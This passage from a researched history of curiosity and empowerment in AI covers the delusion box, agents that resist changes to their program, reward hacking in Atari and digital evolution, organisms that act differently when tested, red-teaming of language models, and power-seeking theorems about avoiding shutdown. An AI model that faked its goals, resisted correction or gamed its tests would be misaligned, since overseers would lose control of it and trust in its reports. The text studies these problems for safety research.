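The first two agents need little evidence that the box exists. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward-seeking agent expects an average of r̄ without the box. It will use the box, at the latest, once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5. For the goal-seeking agent, success loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and faking it takes one, the agent will fake it once it puts the probability above 1 in 512. This threshold falls as the real goal takes more steps to reach.

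The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the agent's history and ρ(h) is the total weight of all environments consistent with that history. If eight equally likely environments are possible and an observation rules out six of them, ρ falls from 1 to 0.25. A picture that the agent has programmed the box to show rules out nothing further, because every environment containing the box would produce the same picture. To learn more, the agent has to look at the real world.

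Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and only some of the arguments amount to proofs. Their argument about knowledge-seeking covers an agent that already knows how its environment works. They expect that an agent still learning about its environment would behave similarly.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes a possible alternative to knowledge-seeking for avoiding the box, which is to calculate an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. A robot whose model included the box would infer that a fake picture does not move the ball. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that agents with bad models will fail in simpler and more serious ways. His example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

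### Agents that protect their own code

Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the agent's program. In one case, the environment could replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its program survives, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that cares only about survival. Omohundro had reached a similar conclusion informally, and Ring and Orseau derived it for a precisely defined but very simplified agent.

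They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, whether by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. They do not discuss whether those threats could include people.

The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't act only to survive, because staying intact is not enough to learn anything. But it must still prevent changes to its program, since a simpleton would learn very little. Ring and Orseau nevertheless conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited" to implement artificial general intelligence, meaning that it would do what its designers had specified. Their argument also implies that it would resist designers who wanted to correct the specification.

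### Why knowledge is hard to fake

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) developed the idea into a full theory of an agent that needs no teacher and aims to explore its world completely. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained why this agent would not deceive itself. It can't create new knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

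Orseau also pointed out that the 2011 agent works only in environments where nothing happens by chance. In other environments, it could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Schmidhuber had identified the same problem 20 years earlier.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed the flaw by changing what the agent maximises. One form of the older utility is −log₂ ξ(e), which rewards improbable observations. The newer one is a form of information gain, a measure Schmidhuber had used in 1995:

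u = H(w) − H(w′)

- e is the agent's latest observation, and ξ(e) is the probability the agent gave it beforehand.
- w is the agent's set of beliefs before the observation, with a probability for each possible environment, and w′ is the same set afterwards.
- H measures how uncertain those beliefs are, in bits.

The old formula gives the agent a reward of 1 bit for every flicker of a pixel it already knows to be random, while the new one gives no reward. Suppose instead that the agent believes a button either always turns on a light or never does, and considers the two equally likely. Both formulas then give 1 bit for the first press and nothing afterwards.

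The new formula also limits the total reward, because the intermediate terms cancel out, as they do with the sealed test for compression progress. An agent that begins with 500 bits of uncertainty can never earn more than 500 bits of reward. Yudkowsky's encryption device would therefore be of little use to an ideal agent of this kind. Once the agent understood how the device worked, each random key would just be more noise. But a real agent can only approximate the ideal agent's beliefs, and might still mistake a decrypted message for a discovery.

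The argument also depends on the agent's memory, because an agent that forgot something could mistake relearning it for learning it for the first time. Orseau told MIRI that he and Ring had studied environments that could alter an agent's memory, and that the agent would generally have difficulty noticing the change.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested simplified versions of these agents in small simulated mazes. Each maze contained a dispenser that gave out rewards at random. In the simplest setting, agents using the older type of formula stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because nothing else was unpredictable. The newer agent had nothing left to learn and wandered. In a setting with more to discover, an agent of the newer type found the dispenser at about step 36, ignored it, and had explored over 90% of the maze by step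 440. The agents planned only six steps ahead, so the experiments provide little evidence about how more capable agents would treat their surroundings.

### A knowledge-seeker's attitude to people

The agent that walked past the dispenser behaved as its designers intended. Replacing reward with knowledge stops the agent from cheating on its goal, but leaves it indifferent to anything people value that it can't learn from. People themselves would matter to it only as things to learn about, like the vases that a curious robot drops.

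People also have one fewer way to influence Orseau's agent. AIXI's teachers can guide it with rewards, at least until it learns to take control of the rewards. Orseau's agent does not need teachers, so people could influence it only by changing what there is to learn or by altering its program, and it has a reason to stop them from altering its program.

Such an agent might also seek power. *Universal AI maximizes variational empowerment*, a 2025 LessWrong post, summarises a paper that connects approximations of AIXI with empowerment. According to the post, even a purely curious agent with no external reward could seek power, since influence over the world helps it learn. This is plausible for an agent that plans far ahead, but the argument concerns idealised agents, and none of the maze experiments tested it.

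### The 2020 theorem

A reward-seeking agent also has to explore, and AIXI doesn't always explore enough. Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI can settle for a mediocre option and never discover a better one. Theorists responded by designing agents that explore enough to guarantee that they eventually behave optimally. Two of these, BayesExp and Inq, explore like Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent whenever they expect to learn enough by doing so.

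Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this guarantee is dangerous. An agent has it, in the strong form, if in every environment that a computer could simulate

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as time goes on. Here V(h) is the future reward the agent can expect after history h, and V*(h) is the most that any agent could expect from the same position. The second definition matters, because an agent at the bottom of a well is behaving optimally if nothing could get it out.

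The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that there is no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has recognisable opportunities to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues point out that hospitals take pens away from some psychiatric patients to remove such opportunities, and that anyone who has lost all of them has lost a great many other abilities too.

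The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to try something, such as jumping off a roof, but stops after a certain number of attempts.
2. Imagine another environment that has been identical so far, in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the guarantee has to cover it.
3. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without jumping. If it never jumps again, it keeps missing out on the maximum reward in the second environment, which violates the guarantee.
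4. The agent therefore has to try everything again and again, for as long as it has the opportunity.
5. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε at 1%, this is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

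Much of reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming, much as Schmidhuber did with his "benign enough" environment, that an agent can always get back to where it was before a mistake. This is true in most video games, which can be restarted, but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase.

The theorem doesn't directly cover Orseau and colleagues' 2013 agent, which has no reward to optimise. They had shown that this agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, where it would stop learning. But an agent can avoid a trap only if it has some reason to expect one, and the theorem concerns agents that must test even actions they believe are fatal.

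The proof is as certain as its assumptions, but it gives no estimate of how long destruction takes. It applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment, which no practical system has. It matters mainly to theorists, because it rules out a standard of good behaviour that had seemed modest. In a discussion of the result on an AI alignment forum, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader asked what weaker guarantee would still be useful. The reply was that there was no really good answer, apart from the paper's own suggestion of learning from a mentor.

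### Stopping early or asking a mentor

One remedy is to let the agent stop exploring, as AIXI does. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a second action that may give a reward of 1 from some unknown time onwards, or never. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another attempt is no longer worthwhile. The agent might be wrong and lose half its possible reward forever. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world.

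Their other remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who may be a person, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn from watching. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero.

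They tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than BayesExp, Inq, a third agent with a similar guarantee, and the mentor. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee gave the mentor control in about 7% of steps.

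Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best possible behaviour. If the mentor never tries something useful, Mentee may never discover it. The mentor also has to be trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, so it can still destroy itself by misjudging an action it expects to be rewarding. Human control is temporary, because the mentor chooses fewer and fewer actions and cannot veto the others.

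They discuss giving people a veto, and prefer it where the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. But a mentor might avoid a complicated and dangerous series of actions only because they would never think of it, and then fail to recognise the danger when an agent tried it. Researchers working on practical safe exploration have tried many other methods, such as allowing only actions that the agent can probably undo.

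The paper ends by comparing exploration to childhood. Parents spend years making sure that a child's mistakes lead to a broken arm at worst, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI needs more theory about "parenting". Developmental roboticists had argued since 2000 that people should raise robots, though mainly so that the robots would learn more.

### From universal agents to safety research

Hutter's group knew both subjects well. His overview of the field, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), cites Schmidhuber's 2007 paper on curiosity and Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box. Aslanides and colleagues hoped that AI safety researchers would use their software. Hutter later gave a keynote on the safety of superintelligence, transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*. In it, he said he was surprised that earlier speakers had apparently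 not mentioned superintelligence.

Three members of this circle had a lasting influence on safety research. Shane Legg wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Hutter and then co-founded DeepMind, where he became chief AGI scientist. He links the two fields mainly through the people he worked with, since his thesis was about intelligence in general rather than curiosity.

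Orseau's research moved from curiosity to human control. In 2011, he and Ring described agents with good reasons to protect themselves from interference. In 2016, he and Stuart Armstrong published *Safely interruptible agents*, on how people can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites that paper alongside Orseau's work on knowledge-seeking and a research agenda from MIRI, so theorists in this tradition still read work on both subjects.

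Jan Leike, another of Hutter's doctoral students, analysed knowledge-seeking agents in a 2015 paper with Hutter, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, and in his 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. He then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, and at DeepMind. He later co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent AI and moved to Anthropic in 2024.

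In 2017 Leike, Orseau and Legg wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* with five colleagues at DeepMind. The paper provides small simulated worlds for testing whether an agent explores safely, exploits flaws in its reward or interferes with its off switch.

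## 2016–2019: Curiosity in deep reinforcement learning

Around 2016, curiosity became a practical tool in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. These networks could already beat people at many Atari 2600 video games but did badly at games where points are rare. The best-known example was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player searches underground rooms for keys and treasure while avoiding traps. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps. Researchers therefore began to reward agents for exploring.

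The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a situation. On the nth visit it might be 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Most Atari screens never recur exactly, so in 2016 a group at DeepMind estimated the count from how familiar a screen looked. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent using this method explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and reached a best score of 6,600.

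### The intrinsic curiosity module

Schmidhuber had stopped rewarding raw prediction error in 1991 because of the noise trap. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues returned to it in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They knew that learning progress was a possible solution, but wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure it, so they changed what the agent has to predict. In their example, an agent watching leaves in a breeze will be curious about them forever if it has to predict every pixel, even though the leaves don't affect it.

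Their intrinsic curiosity module works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each screen s into a list of numbers, φ(s).
2. An inverse model compares φ(s_t) with φ(s_{t+1}) and guesses which action a_t the agent took in between. The program trains the encoder and this model together, so φ keeps details that reveal the action and has no reason to keep the leaves.
3. A forward model uses φ(s_t) and a_t to predict the next list, φ̂(s_{t+1}).

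The reward is the forward model's error,

r_int = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where η sets the size of the bonus.

Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity module in a maze built from the game Doom, where the only external reward was for reaching a goal. When the goal was 270 steps away, curious agents always learned to reach it, while agents without curiosity never did. At 350 steps, curious agents succeeded in 66% of runs. They still solved the 270-step task when white noise covered 40% of the picture, while agents that predicted pixels struggled.

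In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for curiosity got through about 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, perhaps because dying early stopped it from seeing anything new. This is a small, real example of an agent protecting itself for the sake of another goal, although it learned this by trial and error and had no concept of being switched off.

Pathak and colleagues did not report a score on Montezuma's Revenge. The closest figure comes from Burda and colleagues, who tested a similar bonus for forward prediction error with random instead of learned features. That agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

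### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had the agent predict something that involves no chance. A "target" network with random, permanently fixed settings turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is

i_t = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

where f is the target network and f̂ the predictor. The numbers mean nothing in themselves, but the same screen always gives the same ones. The predictor is accurate on screens like those it has trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error works as a measure of novelty.

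With this bonus added to the game's own reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. One longer run passed the first level and scored 17,500. Even without the game's reward, agents consistently found more than half of the level's 24 rooms. They were worse at long-term planning. Finishing the level requires saving two keys for the last two doors, but the agents usually used their keys on earlier doors that gave an immediate reward.

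### Go-Explore

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) blamed the remaining failures on curiosity rewards themselves. An agent uses up the reward in an area as it explores, so if it wanders off halfway through, no reward is left to lead it back. They called this problem detachment. In a second problem, derailment, the agent tries to return to a promising place, but its random exploratory actions knock it off the route.

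Go-Explore, developed at Uber AI Labs, computes no curiosity reward. It keeps an archive of places instead:

1. Shrink each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels, and treat screens that then look the same as one "cell".
2. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring those that the agent has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
3. Return to it by reloading a saved copy of the game.
4. Take up to 100 mostly random actions.
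5. Add any new cells to the archive, and update a known cell if the new route to it scores higher or is shorter.

A neural network then learns from the best routes while the program adds random disturbances, so that the network can't just memorise the moves. In some versions the researchers defined cells by facts about the game, such as the room number and the keys held. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) improved the method and added a version that returns to a cell by playing instead of reloading the game.

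| Method | Average score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 |
| Forward prediction error | 400 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, 2019 | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore, 2019, with facts about the game | 666,474 |
| Go-Explore, 2020, with facts about the game | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore, 2020, with facts about the game but no reloading | 97,728 |

The human world record at the time was about 1.2 million. The scores aren't fully comparable, because reloading a saved game is a large advantage that the other methods lacked. The last row shows the result without this advantage but still with the facts about the game.

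### The noisy television

Deep learning researchers renamed Schmidhuber's noise trap the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, using prediction error as the reward. They saw no sign of the trap in the games, so they built an environment that contained one.

The agent started in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal, and received one point for reaching the goal. It never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. This "drastically" slowed learning, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

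The television affected both kinds of agent they tested, including one with the inverse model of Pathak and colleagues. That model filters out noise the agent doesn't cause, but here the agent could change the channel. The model probably had to encode the picture to infer that the agent had done so. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also describes this weakness.

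Researchers came across the trap by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. To prevent agents from memorising moves, they had the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time. The agent rewarded for forward prediction error kept going back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it through the door. Random network distillation was supposed to avoid the trap, but *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that the method's bonus was highest when the agent watched a noisy television that it carried around the maze.

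A curiosity-driven agent that keeps watching a television with random channels is reward hacking by the usual definition, but Burda and colleagues describe the behavior as a limitation in handling randomness, which makes it sound more like inefficient exploration. One way to decide between the two is to ask whether a better learner would stop watching. An inefficient explorer should improve as its model improves, but even a perfect model can't predict random channels. Better prediction only makes the television more attractive by comparison, because the agent earns less curiosity reward from everything else.

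"Inefficient" is still a fair description of how the agent performed at reaching the goal. The external reward never changed, and some agents eventually reached the goal. The agent also didn't tamper with the program that calculated its reward.

Go-Explore produced a clearer case of reward hacking. It found a little-known bug that let the player stay in a treasure room indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points kept appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before training the final network. This was possible because they recognised the bug and had time to inspect the results before anyone relied on them.

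### Exploration as a source of harm

Curiosity researchers wanted agents to explore more, while *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, treated exploration as a source of accidents. Amodei and colleagues noted that an Atari agent can lose only points or a life, but a robot helicopter can crash. They also warned that agents with a consistent exploration strategy could do more harm than agents acting at random, because a bad plan carried out over many steps may be more insidious than a single bad action. Curiosity bonuses are meant to produce this kind of sustained exploration.

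Engineers often deal with the danger by programming in a fixed response, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this would fail in complex settings, where nobody can list every possible accident in advance. Their alternatives included:

- penalising rare disasters more heavily than an average score would
- learning from human demonstrations, so that the agent has less to try out
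- exploring in simulation first and acting more cautiously in the real world
- letting the agent explore freely only where it can recover from any mistake
- asking a person before taking risky actions

Human oversight of exploration is difficult because an agent may explore too often, or too fast, for people to check its actions. The agent also has to recognise which actions are risky. Amodei and colleagues thought a little prior knowledge would often be enough for this. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can work out that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

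Once the agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls". They suggested that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the exploration bonus high.

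Burda and colleagues' decision to let the curiosity reward continue past "game over" may have encouraged this. They argued that an agent that loses all future reward when it dies would be too cautious to attempt a difficult jump into a secret room. On a physical robot, the same choice would remove a reason for caution.

Ecoffet and colleagues described the same conflict in a more realistic setting. If designers tell a robot searching for disaster survivors to avoid damaging itself, it may learn not to explore, because early exploration is much more likely to cause damage than to find anyone. They also saw a danger in exploring by reloading a simulator. An agent that can replay identical traffic will eventually find a way to run across a busy motorway, and may prefer that route to a longer one over a bridge.

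Real accidents also have causes outside the algorithm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines crashes involving self-driving cars, whose makers advertise that they improve their software with data from cars on the road. It attributes the accidents mainly to people neglecting safety measures, and cites American investigators who blamed one company's "inadequate safety culture".

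### Who cited whom

By 2018 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, worked at OpenAI alongside Yuri Burda and Harrison Edwards. Neither of the two 2018 curiosity papers cites *Concrete Problems*, nor do Pathak and colleagues. The large-scale study uses the word "alignment", but to mean the match between curiosity and a game's score. Its curious agents beat random ones in at least 70% of the Atari games. The researchers attributed this to game designers' skill at leading players from one new thing to the next, though the real world is not designed this way.

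The citations are probably missing because the curiosity researchers considered safety irrelevant to agents playing video games. Lack of contact can't explain the omission, since the agents in both OpenAI papers were trained with an algorithm that Schulman had developed, and the paper on random network distillation cites work on learning skills without rewards that Edwards had written with Amodei.

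Amodei and colleagues cite work on intrinsic motivation in deep learning and Ring and Orseau's delusion box. They also cite work on empowerment in a passage on measuring an agent's influence. They do not cite Schmidhuber or Oudeyer. They propose testing whether agents avoid side effects in simulated worlds from an intrinsic motivation paper, which contain lava, rooms and keys.

The Go-Explore papers cite *Concrete Problems*. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their algorithm could search a simulator for many different catastrophes, which a robot could then learn to avoid before it entered the real world. This would make thorough exploration useful for safety, but they didn't test the idea. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam, who had published a curiosity method in 2017, worked with Alex Ray and Amodei on Safety Gym. This set of simulated tasks, released in 2019, was designed to measure how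 much damage agents do while they learn.

### Anecdotes from digital evolution

Three members of the Go-Explore team, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, came from digital evolution, in which programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes and the best performers survive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 stories, chosen from 90 submissions, that researchers in the field had mostly passed on by word of mouth.

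In one experiment, researchers evolved programs to match correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which every program got perfect marks on the test. In another, players competed at a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved to choose squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. In a third, Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted.

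Lehman and colleagues presented the stories mainly as evidence of evolution's creativity, and compared some of them to tales of a genie who grants wishes too literally. Safety researchers were already using such examples. Amodei and colleagues had described an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead worked as a radio, picking up signals from a nearby computer. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of systems that had met their goals as written but not as intended. The list drew on the new collection. By 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues were citing the collection and *Concrete Problems* together as sources on reward hacking.

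The stories suit this purpose because they involve real programs and no malice. They don't show how common the problem is, since Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking submissions. Lehman also brought the safety agenda into his field. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggests that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight, and notes that researchers usually avoid the problem by choosing experiments where little can go wrong.

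### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Agents that explore too little became a problem again in testing language models. Before releasing a model, developers look for prompts that make it produce harmful text, a practice called red-teaming. A second model can be rewarded for finding these prompts, but it tends to find a few that work and repeat them. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones. Pulkit Agrawal, who had helped invent the intrinsic curiosity module, was a co-author. The system found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a chatbot trained to avoid such replies.

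The searching model could also earn a high score with nonsense that fooled the program judging toxicity, so the researchers added a reward for natural language. *DiveR-CT*, a paper by Zhao, Xu and colleagues presented in 2025, reported that a bonus for differing from all past prompts stops producing new ideas as the record of those prompts grows. It proposed treating harmfulness as a threshold to pass instead of a score to maximise, which leaves the searching model freer to vary its prompts.

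Researchers also use curiosity to train the models themselves. Training on human preferences tends to make a model's answers more alike. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) countered this with a bonus for novelty. It reported more varied answers that matched people's preferences about as well as before.

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied curiosity to mathematics problems, where a model usually gets a reward only if its final answer is correct. One of its bonuses is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the words in its own answer. This favours unusual solutions among correct answers and penalises the most confident wrong answers. The method improved scores on a difficult American mathematics competition by about three points. A string of random words would also have a low probability, so the bonus has to stay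 small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

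## 2016–2026: Empowerment as a tool and a warning in safety research

Safety researchers have used empowerment more than any other form of intrinsic motivation. They first considered it as a way to limit what an AI system could do, and later as a way for a system to help people without knowing their goals. Polani and Christoph Salge, who had both worked on the measure at Hertfordshire, did some of this research. Most of the other researchers changed the formula, some so much that they kept little more than the name.

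### Penalising an agent's influence

An agent rewarded for empowerment tries to increase its influence. Amodei and colleagues considered subtracting empowerment from the agent's reward instead. In their example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. A penalty on the robot's actions would miss this risk, so the penalty has to apply to what the robot could do.

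Amodei and colleagues also explained why this penalty would fail. Empowerment ignores how much each outcome matters, so a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses gives a robot 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a switch for a bedside lamp. A robot gets 4 bits if someone writes down which of 16 gestures it makes, even if its only effect is to change a few words in a notebook. The penalty could even encourage damage, because a robot can lower its empowerment by breaking a vase now, which removes the option of breaking it later. They still found it encouraging that such a simple formula captured a general notion of influence, and they suggested looking for better variants.

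In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, including Orseau and Legg, discussed agents that maximise their own empowerment. Such an agent would avoid irreversible damage, because that damage removes options. But it would also have a reason to interfere with changes it had not caused, and penalising only losses of empowerment would miss some side effects. They instead penalised agents for making situations harder to reach.

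Alexander Turner raised another objection in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An agent's empowerment can jump abruptly when the designer changes the time horizon, and the choice of horizon is arbitrary. He and his colleagues developed a method that penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Both methods still aim to limit what an agent could do, but without using information theory.

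### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that robots should increase empowerment, both their own and that of the people around them. The Three Laws, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani objected that robots do not understand words such as "harm", and that even lawyers argue about what counts as harm. Language models have since made it much easier for robots to interpret such words, but they have not settled what counts as harm.

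Their proposal uses the original formula three times, changing whose actions and whose senses it measures:

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose senses | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | The robot preserves itself |
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | The robot protects the person and keeps out of the way |
| Transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | The robot stays within the person's influence and responds predictably |

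In one simulation, a laser beam stops a person from crossing a room. A robot can safely block the beam with its body. The program calculates the person's empowerment for every place where the robot could stand. The robot's position makes no difference when it is far from the person. Empowerment is low when the robot is right beside the person, because it is an obstacle there. It is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past.

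If the person can reach 12 distinguishable places while the beam is on and 24 while the robot blocks it, blocking the beam adds log₂ 24 − log₂ 12 = 1 bit to the person's empowerment. A robot that maximises human empowerment will step into the beam, even though nobody has told it what lasers do or where the person wants to go. If the person is too far away to reach the beam within the time horizon, the robot gains nothing by blocking it.

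The robot needs a good model of what the person can do and perceive. It also has to look far enough ahead. Salge and Polani compare this with environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later. A robot with a short horizon would treat such a restriction only as a loss.

Another simulation includes a safety device that switches the robot off when a person comes near. The robot's own empowerment falls to zero there, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away from people. Transfer empowerment works against this because it is slightly higher at the distance where the device takes effect, since the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it. Salge and Polani note that control over something two agents share is limited, so the person gains control over the robot's position only as the robot loses it. The 2013 survey had treated the robot's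 "death aversion" as a merit, whereas this proposal also rewards the robot for staying where a person can stop it.

Whether the robot stays there depends on how the designer weights the three quantities. A strict order of priority would not work, because the robot can nearly always find some small way to increase human empowerment and would never get to the other two. In a computer game that used a weighted sum, a companion character reversed Asimov's order by first saving itself while the player took minor damage, and then rescuing the player. Salge and Polani argue that this may still benefit the player, who loses a little health but keeps the companion, provided the companion has predicted the damage correctly.

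### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro had argued informally that agents with almost any goal would seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present situation, and γ is the discount rate.
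- R is a reward function, which represents one possible goal, and E is the average over many such functions.
- V*(s) is the most discounted reward that any agent could collect from s onwards.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the agent can no longer affect.
- The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently switched-off agent has one possible future, and its POWER is 0.5. An agent that can go straight to any of k places and stay there has POWER k/(k + 1), which is 0.67 for two places, 0.8 for four and 0.99 for a hundred. Its empowerment is log₂ k, so each doubling of k adds one bit of empowerment but raises POWER by less than the doubling before.

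Turner and colleagues also give cases where empowerment is misleading. In one kind of case, an agent enters a red or black room at each of two steps. Two sequences of rooms are possible if the first choice fixes the second, and four if it doesn't. Empowerment is 1 bit either way, whether measured over one step or two, because it counts only where the agent could be at the end. POWER is usually higher when the agent can choose twice. They concede that a modified form of empowerment might handle such cases.

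In their theorems, a claim about "most" goals means that, for any reward function, the claim holds for most ways of rearranging its rewards among situations. If an agent must end up switched off, still on in room A or still on in room B, the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be arranged among those outcomes in six ways. Being switched off is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. With a hundred rooms, being switched off would be best in about 1% of arrangements.

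One theorem applies at every discount rate. If the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the action with more options as favour the alternative. This condition is hard to meet. Another theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. These agents tend to move towards larger sets of possible final situations, so they tend to avoid being switched off.

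The proofs assume a finite world and an agent that knows its present situation completely and behaves optimally. They also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and write that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Within those limits, the theorems show that power-seeking is not only something people project onto machines.

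Turner and colleagues also draw on curiosity research to support their claim that agents with different goals use the same means. They cite the finding by Burda's group that avoiding death in Atari games helps curious agents as well as those trying to win. They do not establish when an agent's pursuit of power would reduce other people's power.

### Helping people without knowing their goals

An assistant usually has to guess what someone wants. Polani, working with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Microsoft, tested an alternative. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

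R = R_original + c × E_human

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c sets its weight.

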